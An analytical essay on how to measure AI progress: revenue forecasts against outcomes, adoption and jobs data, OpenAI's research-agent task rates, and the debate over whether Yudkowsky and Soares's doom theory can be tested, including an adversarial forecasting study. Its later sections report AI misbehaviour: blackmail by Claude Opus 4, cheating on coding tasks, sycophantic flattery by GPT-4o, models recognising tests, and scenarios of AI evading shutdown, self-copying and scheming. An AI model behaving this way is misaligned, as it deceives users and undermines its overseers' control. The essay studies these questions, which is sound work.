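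An assessment made after the fact can be as good as an advance forecast at showing how much AI improved, provided the assessor cannot choose the tests after seeing the scores and the scoring requires little judgement. It can show how surprising the improvement was only if somebody recorded probabilities beforehand, or if a rule such as extending the trend gives them without using the outcome. Otherwise the assessor has to imagine not knowing the result, which students in Fischhoff's study struggled to do even for a war they had only just read about.

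## Revenue, work and the economy as evidence

Some people prefer to judge AI by its effects on the economy, because test scores have problems and users can misjudge how much AI helps them. Developers in METR's study thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The commentator Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who consider AI a normal technology look at market indicators. Economic measures seem a sensible check, because a company can't train a model to raise national output the way it can train one on questions like those in a benchmark. But revenue, jobs and output depend on much more than what AI can do, and recently they have given very different impressions of its progress.

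### AI as a normal technology

The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. After researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies have to build products with it, people have to decide to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them.

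Benchmarks measure only how good AI methods are. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models are good at recalling, and leaves out much of what lawyers do. But even with a perfect measure of a model's ability, we still wouldn't know whether anybody had built a useful product with it.

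Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, called this a very weak claim, which many readers find almost tautological. They thought it would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, was more guarded. He said the framework is correct unless something like self-improvement causes a break with the past, though he still doubted that any lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

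On this view, flat economic statistics don't prove that AI has stalled. If the effects take decades, they would be small in 2026 whether AI's abilities were improving quickly or slowly.

### Whether slow adoption is an excuse

Economists had a similar debate about computers. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later Paul David compared computers with electric motors, which went on sale in the 1880s but weren't common in factories until the 1920s. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, older factories drove every machine from a single shaft connected to a steam engine. To get the full benefit of electricity, owners had to give each workstation its own motor and redesign the factory. American productivity boomed from 1997 to 2004, around the time many companies finished fitting computers into their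 work.

The same newsletter examines an MIT finding, cited by Gary Marcus, that 95% of companies running AI pilots got little or no return. That figure referred to custom-built tools, which often failed because they didn't fit the way people worked. Pilots with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT succeeded 40% of the time.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls this explanation "cope". He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI as capable as a person would be easier to take on because it could read a firm's messages and files in minutes. He says firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on such a system. Since they don't, he concludes that the models aren't good enough.

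Patel thinks the main thing AI models lack is the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and her job includes many such small tasks, so training a model for each would cost more than it saved.

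This is a good argument that the models of 2025 couldn't replace human workers, but a poor measure of progress, because a model could improve enormously and still be unable to learn a job as a new employee does. Patel's explanation is also compatible with slow adoption, since workplaces need time to reorganize around a tool that can't adapt to them.

### Revenue against the forecasts

Patel also made the often-repeated observation that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it much later. Forecasts of AI's effects make it possible to check this.

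| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest survey) | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion (Anthropic) |
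| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most of the LEAP panel) | 5.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem, end of 2025 | 2% (AI Digest survey) | about 0.6% |
| Effect on GDP and employment so far | small (most forecasters) | small |

Patel was right that AI became impressive about as fast as the optimists expected, at least in 2025, when the bullish AI Digest respondents' benchmark forecasts were about right. But even those respondents greatly underestimated revenue. Epoch AI suggests that, measured by revenue, AI is becoming useful faster than even the optimists predicted.

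Part of the 2025 miss might come from forecasters confusing annualised revenue with revenue for the full year. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so in a fast-growing business it is much higher than what the company took in that year. If annualised revenue grew steadily from $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion a year later, the companies took in about $15 billion during 2025. A forecast of $16 billion would therefore have been close to correct for full-year revenue. Epoch AI doubts that many people misread the question this way. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full year.

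The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculates that if they had tripled the correct figure, they would have forecast $19.2 billion, which is still much too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

The forecasts for 2026 were also too low, although *AI 2027* had been nearly right about revenue in 2025. One exception is Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026, which Todd thinks may be too high.

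### What else raises revenue

Revenue depends on the number of customers, how much each one uses, and the price. A company could increase its revenue fivefold by selling an unchanged model to five times as many people. Some customers are start-ups spending investors' money, and they may stop buying when that money runs out. Better models can reduce revenue if they do the same work for a tenth of the price and customers don't find more work for them.

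Total revenue therefore mainly measures adoption. Spending by existing customers after a better model comes out at the same price would be more closely related to ability.

Patel treats revenue as a measure of how capable AI models are. In December 2025 he wrote that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, too low for models as capable as human knowledge workers, whose wages he put at tens of trillions of dollars a year. If those wages total $30 trillion, revenue was only about 1,000 times too low at the end of 2025, and about 300 times too low by July 2026. He also expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, and two companies had already reached $100 billion with more than three years to go. By his measure, models are becoming useful faster than he expected.

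Patel's forecasts have changed too. In 2025 he expected human-level AI within a decade or two. By November 2026, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, he was predicting that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

### GDP and public concern

In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan summarise the evidence that the journalist Derek Thompson gave in spring 2026: GDP growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. In October Todd still saw no large effect from AI on GDP or employment.

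These figures fit the normal-technology view but are weak evidence for it, because most forecasters, including bullish ones such as Todd, expected them too. The AI industry is also still small. Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's.

GDP can also rise without any gain in AI ability, because data centres count as investment while companies are building them. And a real gain might not show up in GDP. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview with Patel that nobody can find computers or smartphones in the GDP figures, because they spread so gradually that growth continued at its usual rate. He expects the same of AI. If he is right, GDP may never settle the argument, since nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without AI.

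Public concern rose less than the AI Digest respondents expected. Some of those with the highest forecasts thought job losses would alarm people. The share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem rose from about 0.4% to 0.6%, which in a poll of 1,000 people is a rise from four people to six. But someone can worry a great deal about AI and still worry more about the cost of living. News coverage can also raise concern when AI itself has not changed, so this share measures attention.

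### AI at work

Stanford's AI Index for 2026, as TinyFish's *Market Pulse* (2026) reports it, found that 88% of organisations use AI and that generative AI reached 53% of the population faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But only 5.7% of work tasks involved AI at the end of 2025. The adoption figures can be much higher because an organisation can count as a user if one team uses a chatbot, and anyone with a phone can try one for free.

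Best Practice AI (2026) summarises a survey of 750 executives in which more than half of the firms had invested in AI. The executives perceived larger productivity gains than the survey's researchers could measure. METR found a similar gap between perception and measurement among programmers, although the gains measured in this survey were positive.

Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* predicted that a few sectors would change rapidly while the wider economy changed slowly. That has held up so far, and software is the clearest example of rapid change. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (AI as Normal Technology, June 2026) therefore uses software as a test case. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI were going to cause mass layoffs, the layoffs should appear there, because AI is very capable at software work and the sector has few regulations.

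Several companies have blamed layoffs on AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor found other explanations in every case they examined. Snap, for example, cut about 1,000 jobs after an activist investor demanded savings. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble. New York State asks companies to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only one had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

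Companies fill in that form themselves and may be less eager to mention AI to a government than to investors. More importantly, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI reduces employment mainly by slowing hiring, so a lack of layoffs shows little. They cite a study by Federal Reserve economists, which found that the number of software engineering jobs has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than it would have without AI. If that has continued for three and a half years, there are now about a tenth fewer of these jobs than there would be without AI. This effect is substantial, but the study leaves out self-employed programmers and relies on an estimate of job growth without AI.

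#### Eight times the code

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. They explain the gap by saying that AI has mostly sped up building software, rather than deciding what to build or delivering something the team can take responsibility for.

A standard formula shows how this could happen. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, total output rises by a factor of

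1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

With *k* at 8, output rises by 30% if coding is about 26% of the work. That share is plausible, since studies of developers' time put coding at 9% to 61% of it. Even if AI then made coding instantaneous, output would be only 36% higher than before AI.

This treats lines of code as a measure of speed, though agents may write longer programs. It also assumes AI can't speed up the other 74% of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor think better models alone won't overcome that limit, because people will remain responsible for what they build and will move on to harder decisions as AI takes over the easier ones.

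### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers face few of the usual obstacles to adoption, since they know the tools well and work for the company that makes them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to a September report with the same main title, estimates how often agents completed the researchers' tasks without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
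|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. Researchers actually wanted these tasks done, so the figures are better evidence of useful ability than most benchmark scores.

OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers give to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In an invented example, if agents always completed 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from 5% to 43% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

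The mix may also have changed in the opposite direction. In its September report, OpenAI found that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks than before, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI could settle this by saving a set of tasks and giving the same ones to old and new agents.

Results also varied by type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents completed 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks. So AI can already do some of the work that surrounds coding, which the calculation of a 36% limit assumed it couldn't do.

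People still mostly decide what to work on. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output between January and August. Researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Use of the agents grew even faster than their success rate. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. But researchers don't pay those prices, and OpenAI's supply of computing power has grown, so these figures measure adoption. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. The poll shows how much they value the model, but METR's trial is a reason not to treat that preference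 as a measure of how fast they work.

### What each side should expect next

Only the OpenAI task data are fairly direct evidence of ability. The other measures mostly show how widely people use AI, or how the economy and the public respond to it.

| Measure | What it mostly reflects | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue | Adoption, and indirectly ability | Higher prices, marketing, customers spending investors' money |
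| Share of people or firms using AI | Adoption | Free access, AI features added to existing software |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | How deeply firms have adopted it | Employers requiring its use, a looser definition of "help" |
| Job losses blamed on AI | Employers' explanations | Cost-cutting, earlier over-hiring |
| GDP | The whole economy | Data-centre construction, unrelated booms |
| Public concern | Attention | News coverage, other problems becoming less urgent |
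| Research tasks agents complete unaided | Ability | Easier tasks, more computing power, lenient grading |

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the amount of code should keep growing much faster than the number of useful products, and the number of software engineers should stay steady or rise as cheaper software increases demand. Rapid replacement of software engineers would be strong evidence against their view, because they expect most other professions to have more protection.

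If slow adoption is the main reason for AI's small economic effects, firms should keep getting more out of a model for years after it comes out, as factories did with electric motors. If Patel was right in 2025 that the models themselves are the problem, those gains should level off quickly, and revenue should jump once models can learn on the job. Researchers could test these predictions by following firms that keep using the same model.

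If AI speeds up its own development, the effects should appear first inside AI companies. Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* that Patel now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. If he is right, OpenAI's agents should complete most of a fixed set of day-long tasks without help and begin to supply the main research ideas, and its models should improve faster as a result. If the agents reach this level and the models improve no faster, something other than the agents' ability must be holding research back, even at a company with few obstacles to using them.

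## The charge that a view of AI cannot be falsified

Patel's prediction about OpenAI's agents could fail within a few years, for everyone to see. Many claims about AI could never be shown wrong in this way, and people in every camp accuse their opponents of holding views that are unfalsifiable in Popper's sense. The fullest recent version of this charge is against Yudkowsky and Soares.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

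Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs, and are replying to critics who think their work will destroy the world. They first summarise the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares, who compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people ended up loving ice cream, which nobody could easily have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will likewise give AIs strange preferences that their developers never intended. Once these AIs are more powerful than people, they argue, the AIs will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want.

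Barnett and his co-authors ask what the theory predicts about systems weaker than an unfriendly superintelligence. If it predicts nothing about them, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not ask for proof that such a superintelligence already exists.

Barnett and his co-authors also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour, because companies train their models to act friendly and many different goals could lead an AI to play along. Barnett and his co-authors reply that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares do, however, count bad behaviour as evidence of "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on programming tasks, and an episode in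 which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his co-authors consider these all human vices, which fit a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives.

These complaints don't fit together perfectly. Barnett and his co-authors also write that the theory most naturally predicts that AIs would be plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If so, the theory can be tested, and the evidence goes against it. They could answer that the theory was testable until Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted it, which would make it a degenerating programme in Lakatos's sense. They do accuse the two men of explaining everything after the fact, but they leave open whether the men reinterpreted their old claims or had always been too vague.

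The theory of human drives is hard to refute too. People blackmail, cheat and flatter each other, so almost any misconduct by an AI will resemble something people do. S.K., a commenter on the essay, gives a possible exception, a persona of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was obsessed with spirals. But a defender of the theory could reply that people join strange cults. To test the two theories, someone would have to list beforehand some behaviours that only one of them allows.

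S.K. adds that human drives would be little comfort, since humans have committed genocide. Another commenter, on a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, thinks the argument about alien preferences is a distraction, because a single selfish, superintelligent human would also be dangerous.

### Two theories that agree until the end

Some defenders of the theory reply that a claim can be tested only against a particular rival. Suppose that in 2015 one person expects AI to remain a set of narrow tools, a second expects capable AI agents that stay safe, and a third expects capable agents that eventually kill everyone. To use invented figures, the first gives capable agents a 5% chance of arriving by 2026, and the other two each give them 80%. If the agents arrive by then, the likelihood ratio is 16 in favour of either the second or the third view over the first. The ratio between the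 second and third views is 1, so the agents' arrival is not evidence for either over the other.

No result before the end could have favoured the second person's view or the third's, so the second can't dismiss the third's view as untestable without admitting the same about their own. This reply works against any critic who expects the same near future as Yudkowsky and Soares but a better outcome.

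A surprising AI result may be strong evidence against the view that AI would stay weak, but it can't support a prediction of disaster over one of safety if the result was equally likely under both.

The reply doesn't justify confidence, because evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves people believing whatever they believed before. Critics point out that someone who foresees an asteroid strike should be able to say where in the sky to look. Similarly, someone whose understanding of intelligence makes them 99% sure of disaster should be able to use it to predict something unusual about weaker AI. That demand is fair for someone who is 99% sure, but less fair for someone who gives disaster a 10% chance because nobody knows what will happen.

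### Whether the theory made early predictions

Defenders also say that people who feared AI made good predictions when most others disagreed. They expected general AI within a lifetime, and expected it to be a single system that acts on its own rather than a collection of separate tools. One defender compares them to someone in a burning room who correctly predicts that the room will get hotter.

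Critics answer that futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to AI, also expected much of this. The critics are right that these successful predictions don't support the theory's claim that AI will be deadly, because optimists made them too. Sempere's complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute failed to foresee large language models also counts against the idea that the two are unusually good at prediction.

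A more specific prediction is that AIs will pursue easily learned substitutes for what their developers wanted. S.K. cites GPT-4o, which flattered users because flattery earned their approval, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid flattery. This seems to support Yudkowsky and Soares, because OpenAI didn't get what it intended. But their critics could say that OpenAI rewarded approval and got the behavior it rewarded. A better test would be a drive that developers neither intended nor rewarded, even by accident. The spirals may be an example, if someone can show where they came from.

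### Dangers without early signs

The theory may also predict very little misbehaviour for now. S.K. points out that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that wanted to do either would gain nothing by trying. Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. Good behaviour today therefore shows little about what a model would do if it could succeed.

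This reply explains why evidence may be scarce, but it doesn't support the view itself, just as the clerk's honest record doesn't make embezzlement more likely.

Evidence also can't count in only one direction. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers have a 20% chance each year of catching a model in serious scheming if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and a 2% chance if they are wrong. Catching one would favour their theory by 10 to 1. A year without a catch would have a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, which is only slightly against it. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore reasonably give bad behaviour much more weight than good behaviour, but they can't give good behaviour no weight. Ten years without a catch, if the years were independent, would favour the other side by more than 7 to 1.

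### Judging an argument by its premises

A commenter under the repost argues that if a future technology logically implies certain risks, it is silly to object that there is no empirical evidence for them. People can judge such an argument by its premises, as Barnett and his co-authors do elsewhere in their essay. They argue that natural selection works only on genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training an AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly, so developers have much finer control. Barnett and his co-authors think this is more like upbringing. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

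S.K. replies that upbringing often fails, for example when it condemns sex outside marriage. Researchers can test this disagreement today by training models towards a goal and seeing what the models pursue in unfamiliar situations.

Another premise is much harder to test. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers can try out their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that those methods must work the first time on AI strong enough to do so. Barnett and his co-authors doubt that the line between weak and strong AI is so sharp. They say Microsoft is too powerful to shut down easily but can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which developers can find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

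Researchers can observe whether that middle stage happens and how well the fixes work during it. But success then could not prove that the fixes will hold once an AI no longer has to accept them. The case for disaster depends heavily on the premise that they won't hold, so part of the case could not be tested during that stage even if researchers settled all its other premises.

The same is true of the Mechanize founders' faith in gradual improvement. If they treat every failure as something for the next version to fix, no failure will count against their view. They could avoid this by stating how frequent or serious failures would have to be in, say, 2028 models for them to give up on the method.

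Judging an argument by its premises also makes it harder to be very sure of its conclusion. If an argument needs five independent premises and each is 90% likely, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. The argument can make its conclusion 99% certain only if each premise is about 99.8% likely.

### Untestable now, untestable in principle, and false

Nobody could check a claim about what was on the far side of the Moon until 1959, when a Soviet probe photographed it. Such claims were still testable in principle, and some of them were true.

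The claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI is of this kind. People could refute it by building such an AI and surviving, though its supporters understandably don't want anyone to try. The claim would also need a time limit, because without one its supporters could still tell survivors ten years later that the disaster was coming.

A claim is untestable in principle if it fits every possible outcome. One example is the claim that an AI has evil intentions that will never affect anything it does. Nobody can use such a claim to predict anything, but being untestable doesn't make it false. The opposite claim, that the AI has no such intentions, is equally untestable, and the two claims can't both be unlikely.

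The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares is partly right, because nobody can fully test their main conclusion yet. That is a good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of it, but not a reason to think the conclusion is false.

### Sceptics whom no result could refute

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes untestable beliefs among both believers and sceptics. Fisher and Severini argue that the debate about whether AI will transform society depends on whether intelligence is possible outside biology and we could recognise it, how far ahead people can forecast technology, and whether technology will keep developing exponentially. They think the answers people give to these three questions are "not liable to scientific proof".

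That seems right about part of the first question. Fisher and Severini describe the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn as holding that intelligence arises only from biological evolution. If that is what the word means, no machine can be intelligent whatever it does, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude is irrelevant. A person can hold this view without being wrong about AI's progress, because it implies nothing about which problems a machine will solve next.

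The view that AI lacks real intelligence becomes a problem when people use it to make forecasts. Someone may say, for example, that AI will therefore never do a lawyer's job. If AI then does the job, they may decide that the job never needed real intelligence, as Gelernter and Hofstadter decided about chess. They may be right about the job, but their forecast was still wrong. A sceptic who thinks real intelligence makes a practical difference should name a task that requires it and accept the result. Marcus did roughly this in his bet with Brundage.

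Fisher and Severini go too far with the other two questions. Back-tests such as Farmer and Lafond's show how quickly forecasting errors grow with time, and anyone can check whether a particular technology is still growing exponentially.

Believers have protected their views in similar ways. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge said that runaway technological progress was inevitable. He added that nobody could yet predict how it would happen, but that this was "not important". Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, but expects newer ones to take over, so he can treat any plateau as a pause between two technologies. He does at least predict when human and artificial intelligence will merge, in the mid-2040s.

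A forecast with a date can't be tested unless it also has a measure. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that by 2025 at the latest, the rate of technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". He didn't say how to measure that rate, so people today could judge him either nearly right or absurdly wrong.

### "Fast", "slowing" and the S-curve

The words "fast" and "slowing" have the same problem as Adams's line. As the FrontierMath scores showed, someone can call 2026 a speed-up or a slowdown depending on which score they use for the start of 2025. Neither claim rules anything out until the person making it names a measure and a rate.

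Predictions of a plateau are especially hard to refute. The forecaster Theodore Modis argues that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for exponential growth. Kurzweil replies that they merely disagree about when the curves will level off. The mathematics shows why they can argue for so long. If *L* is the ceiling, *r* the early growth rate and *t*<sub>0</sub> the date when growth is halfway to the ceiling, the two curves are

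S-curve: *S* = *L* / (1 + *e*<sup>−*r*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>)

exponential: *E* = *L* · *e*<sup>*r*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>

Dividing one by the other gives

*S*/*E* = 1 − *S*/*L*

The S-curve is 10% below the exponential when it reaches 10% of its ceiling, and 50% below when it reaches half. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 covers a 13-fold range, so a single result of that kind couldn't show that growth was slowing, even halfway to the ceiling. People who expect a plateau soon and people who expect exponential growth to continue can therefore both keep their views.

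In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Internet use in the United States is now about 92% and still rising. Modis warned that his 72% figure was only notional. Even so, his forecast was more useful than an undated claim that AI is hitting a wall, because people could find out that it was wrong.

### Results that would count against four views

For each of four common views of AI, the table lists claims that could turn out false. Some of the claims come from people who hold the view, and the last column shows which are only suggestions. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index.

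| View | Measurable claim | Date | Result that would count against it | Where the terms come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid acceleration | AI can take over AI research | End of 2027 | People still do the hardest research at the leading AI companies | Claim and date from AI Futures Project |
| Steady trend | The best ECI score rises about 14 points a year | End of 2027 | A rise of more than 21 points or less than 7 during 2027 | Rate measured by Epoch AI since September 2024; date and limits suggested |
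| Normal technology | The number of American software engineers holds steady or rises | End of 2028 | A fall of a quarter or more as AI takes over their work | Test case chosen by Narayanan and Kapoor; date and size suggested |
| Coming plateau | The best ECI score rises less than 7 points a year | End of 2028 | A rise of 14 points or more during 2028 | Suggested |
| Coming plateau | AI manages at most seven of the ten tasks in the bet with Brundage | End of 2027 | AI manages eight or more | Marcus's side of the bet |

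The ECI figures can distinguish a steady trend from a plateau, but they can't test the normal-technology view, because even a 30-point rise wouldn't contradict it. Someone could consistently believe in both rapid acceleration and normal technology for a few years. Marcus's bet tests a limit on what AI can do, not how fast it improves. AI could improve very quickly and still fail three of the ten tasks.

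None of these results would refute a view outright. AI Futures Project says only that its milestone will "probably" arrive in 2027. If that means 60% and a rival gives 20%, a miss would favour the rival by 2 to 1, because the rival gave a miss an 80% chance and the project gave it 40%. It would take several such misses to discredit the view, provided its holders didn't move the date each time. They should also say beforehand whether the forecast still counts if a government or company deliberately slows its research.

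### Asking opponents to choose the test

Outsiders may choose tests that neither side accepts. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports one that the Forecasting Research Institute organised in April and May 2023.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse so deep that the population or the world economy stayed tiny for a million years.

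Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and held about 35 moderated video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The organisers collected about 250 ideas for questions, most of which would have answers by 2030. For the best questions, participants estimated how likely the event in question was and how it would change their forecast of catastrophe if it happened.

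The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to growing government and public attention to AI risk, not to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

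The two groups did disagree about the near future, but often on questions that mattered little to their main dispute. The table shows median answers. The last two columns give each group's forecast of catastrophe, first if the event happens and then if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned group | Chance, sceptics | Catastrophe forecast, concerned group | Catastrophe forecast, sceptics |
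|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| The American government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| American economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
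| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The two groups disagreed most about mandatory testing, which would not have changed the median forecast in either group. The sceptics were also twice as likely as the other group to expect AI to solve novel mathematical problems. AI has since solved many, including two Millennium problems, but judging by both groups' answers, this should hardly have changed anyone's mind about catastrophe. This illustrates the symmetry argument, because people who expect disaster and people who don't can both expect AI to become very capable. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

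#### The best question they found

The question about evaluators narrowed the disagreement between the groups most, but only slightly. In the pair of opponents whom Rosenberg and colleagues use as typical, a sceptic gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance and a concerned participant gave it 22.9%. The gap of 22.7 percentage points would grow to about 30 if evaluators found the dangerous abilities and shrink to about 19 if they didn't. Weighting these by how likely the pair thought each result was gives an expected gap of between 21 and 22 points, about 5% smaller than before.

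Some of this is unavoidable. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect to become much more worried. If there were more than a 10% chance that some result would raise the forecast to 1%, the forecast should already be above 0.1%. The sceptics would have become ten times as worried if evaluators had found those abilities, but they gave this only a 1% chance.

Each group would have learned most if people it already trusted had changed their minds. The concerned group's forecast would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates. The same news wouldn't change the median sceptic's forecast, so it could increase the disagreement. The sceptics were more interested in whether superforecasters would become worried.

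The groups also used similar arguments for opposite conclusions. Sceptics thought many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants thought many would have to go right for it to survive. Multiplying probabilities can make either outcome look unlikely, depending on which one someone breaks into steps.

#### How far to trust the answers

People may not know what would change their minds. When concerned participants had about ten minutes to forecast the chance of catastrophe if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two incidents, their median answer was 37%. When they had about an hour to consider a similar question, it was 17%, lower than their initial forecast. They also expected new AI policies to affect their forecasts very little, but several later changed their forecasts because of policy. Results that are supposed to count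 against a view of AI should therefore be treated with caution, even when the people who hold that view chose them.

The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers selected because they disagreed, so it can't show how most people would respond. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published it in a scientific journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). People are stubborn in debates on other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

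A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that the concerned group should worry about failing to persuade people with such good forecasting records. Superforecasters' record on AI weakens this argument, because their 2022 forecasts of its progress were far too low. But people who underestimate AI's abilities don't necessarily underestimate its dangers, and the sceptics already expected very capable AI this century.

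The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within a thousand years AI would do severe harm, such as halving the population or making people very unhappy. They disagreed mainly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

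Most of the near-term questions will have answers by 2030, and those answers will show which group forecast those years better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much that should change anyone's forecast for 2100. The participants estimated that no single answer should change it much, but the organisers never asked them how they would react to several surprises together.
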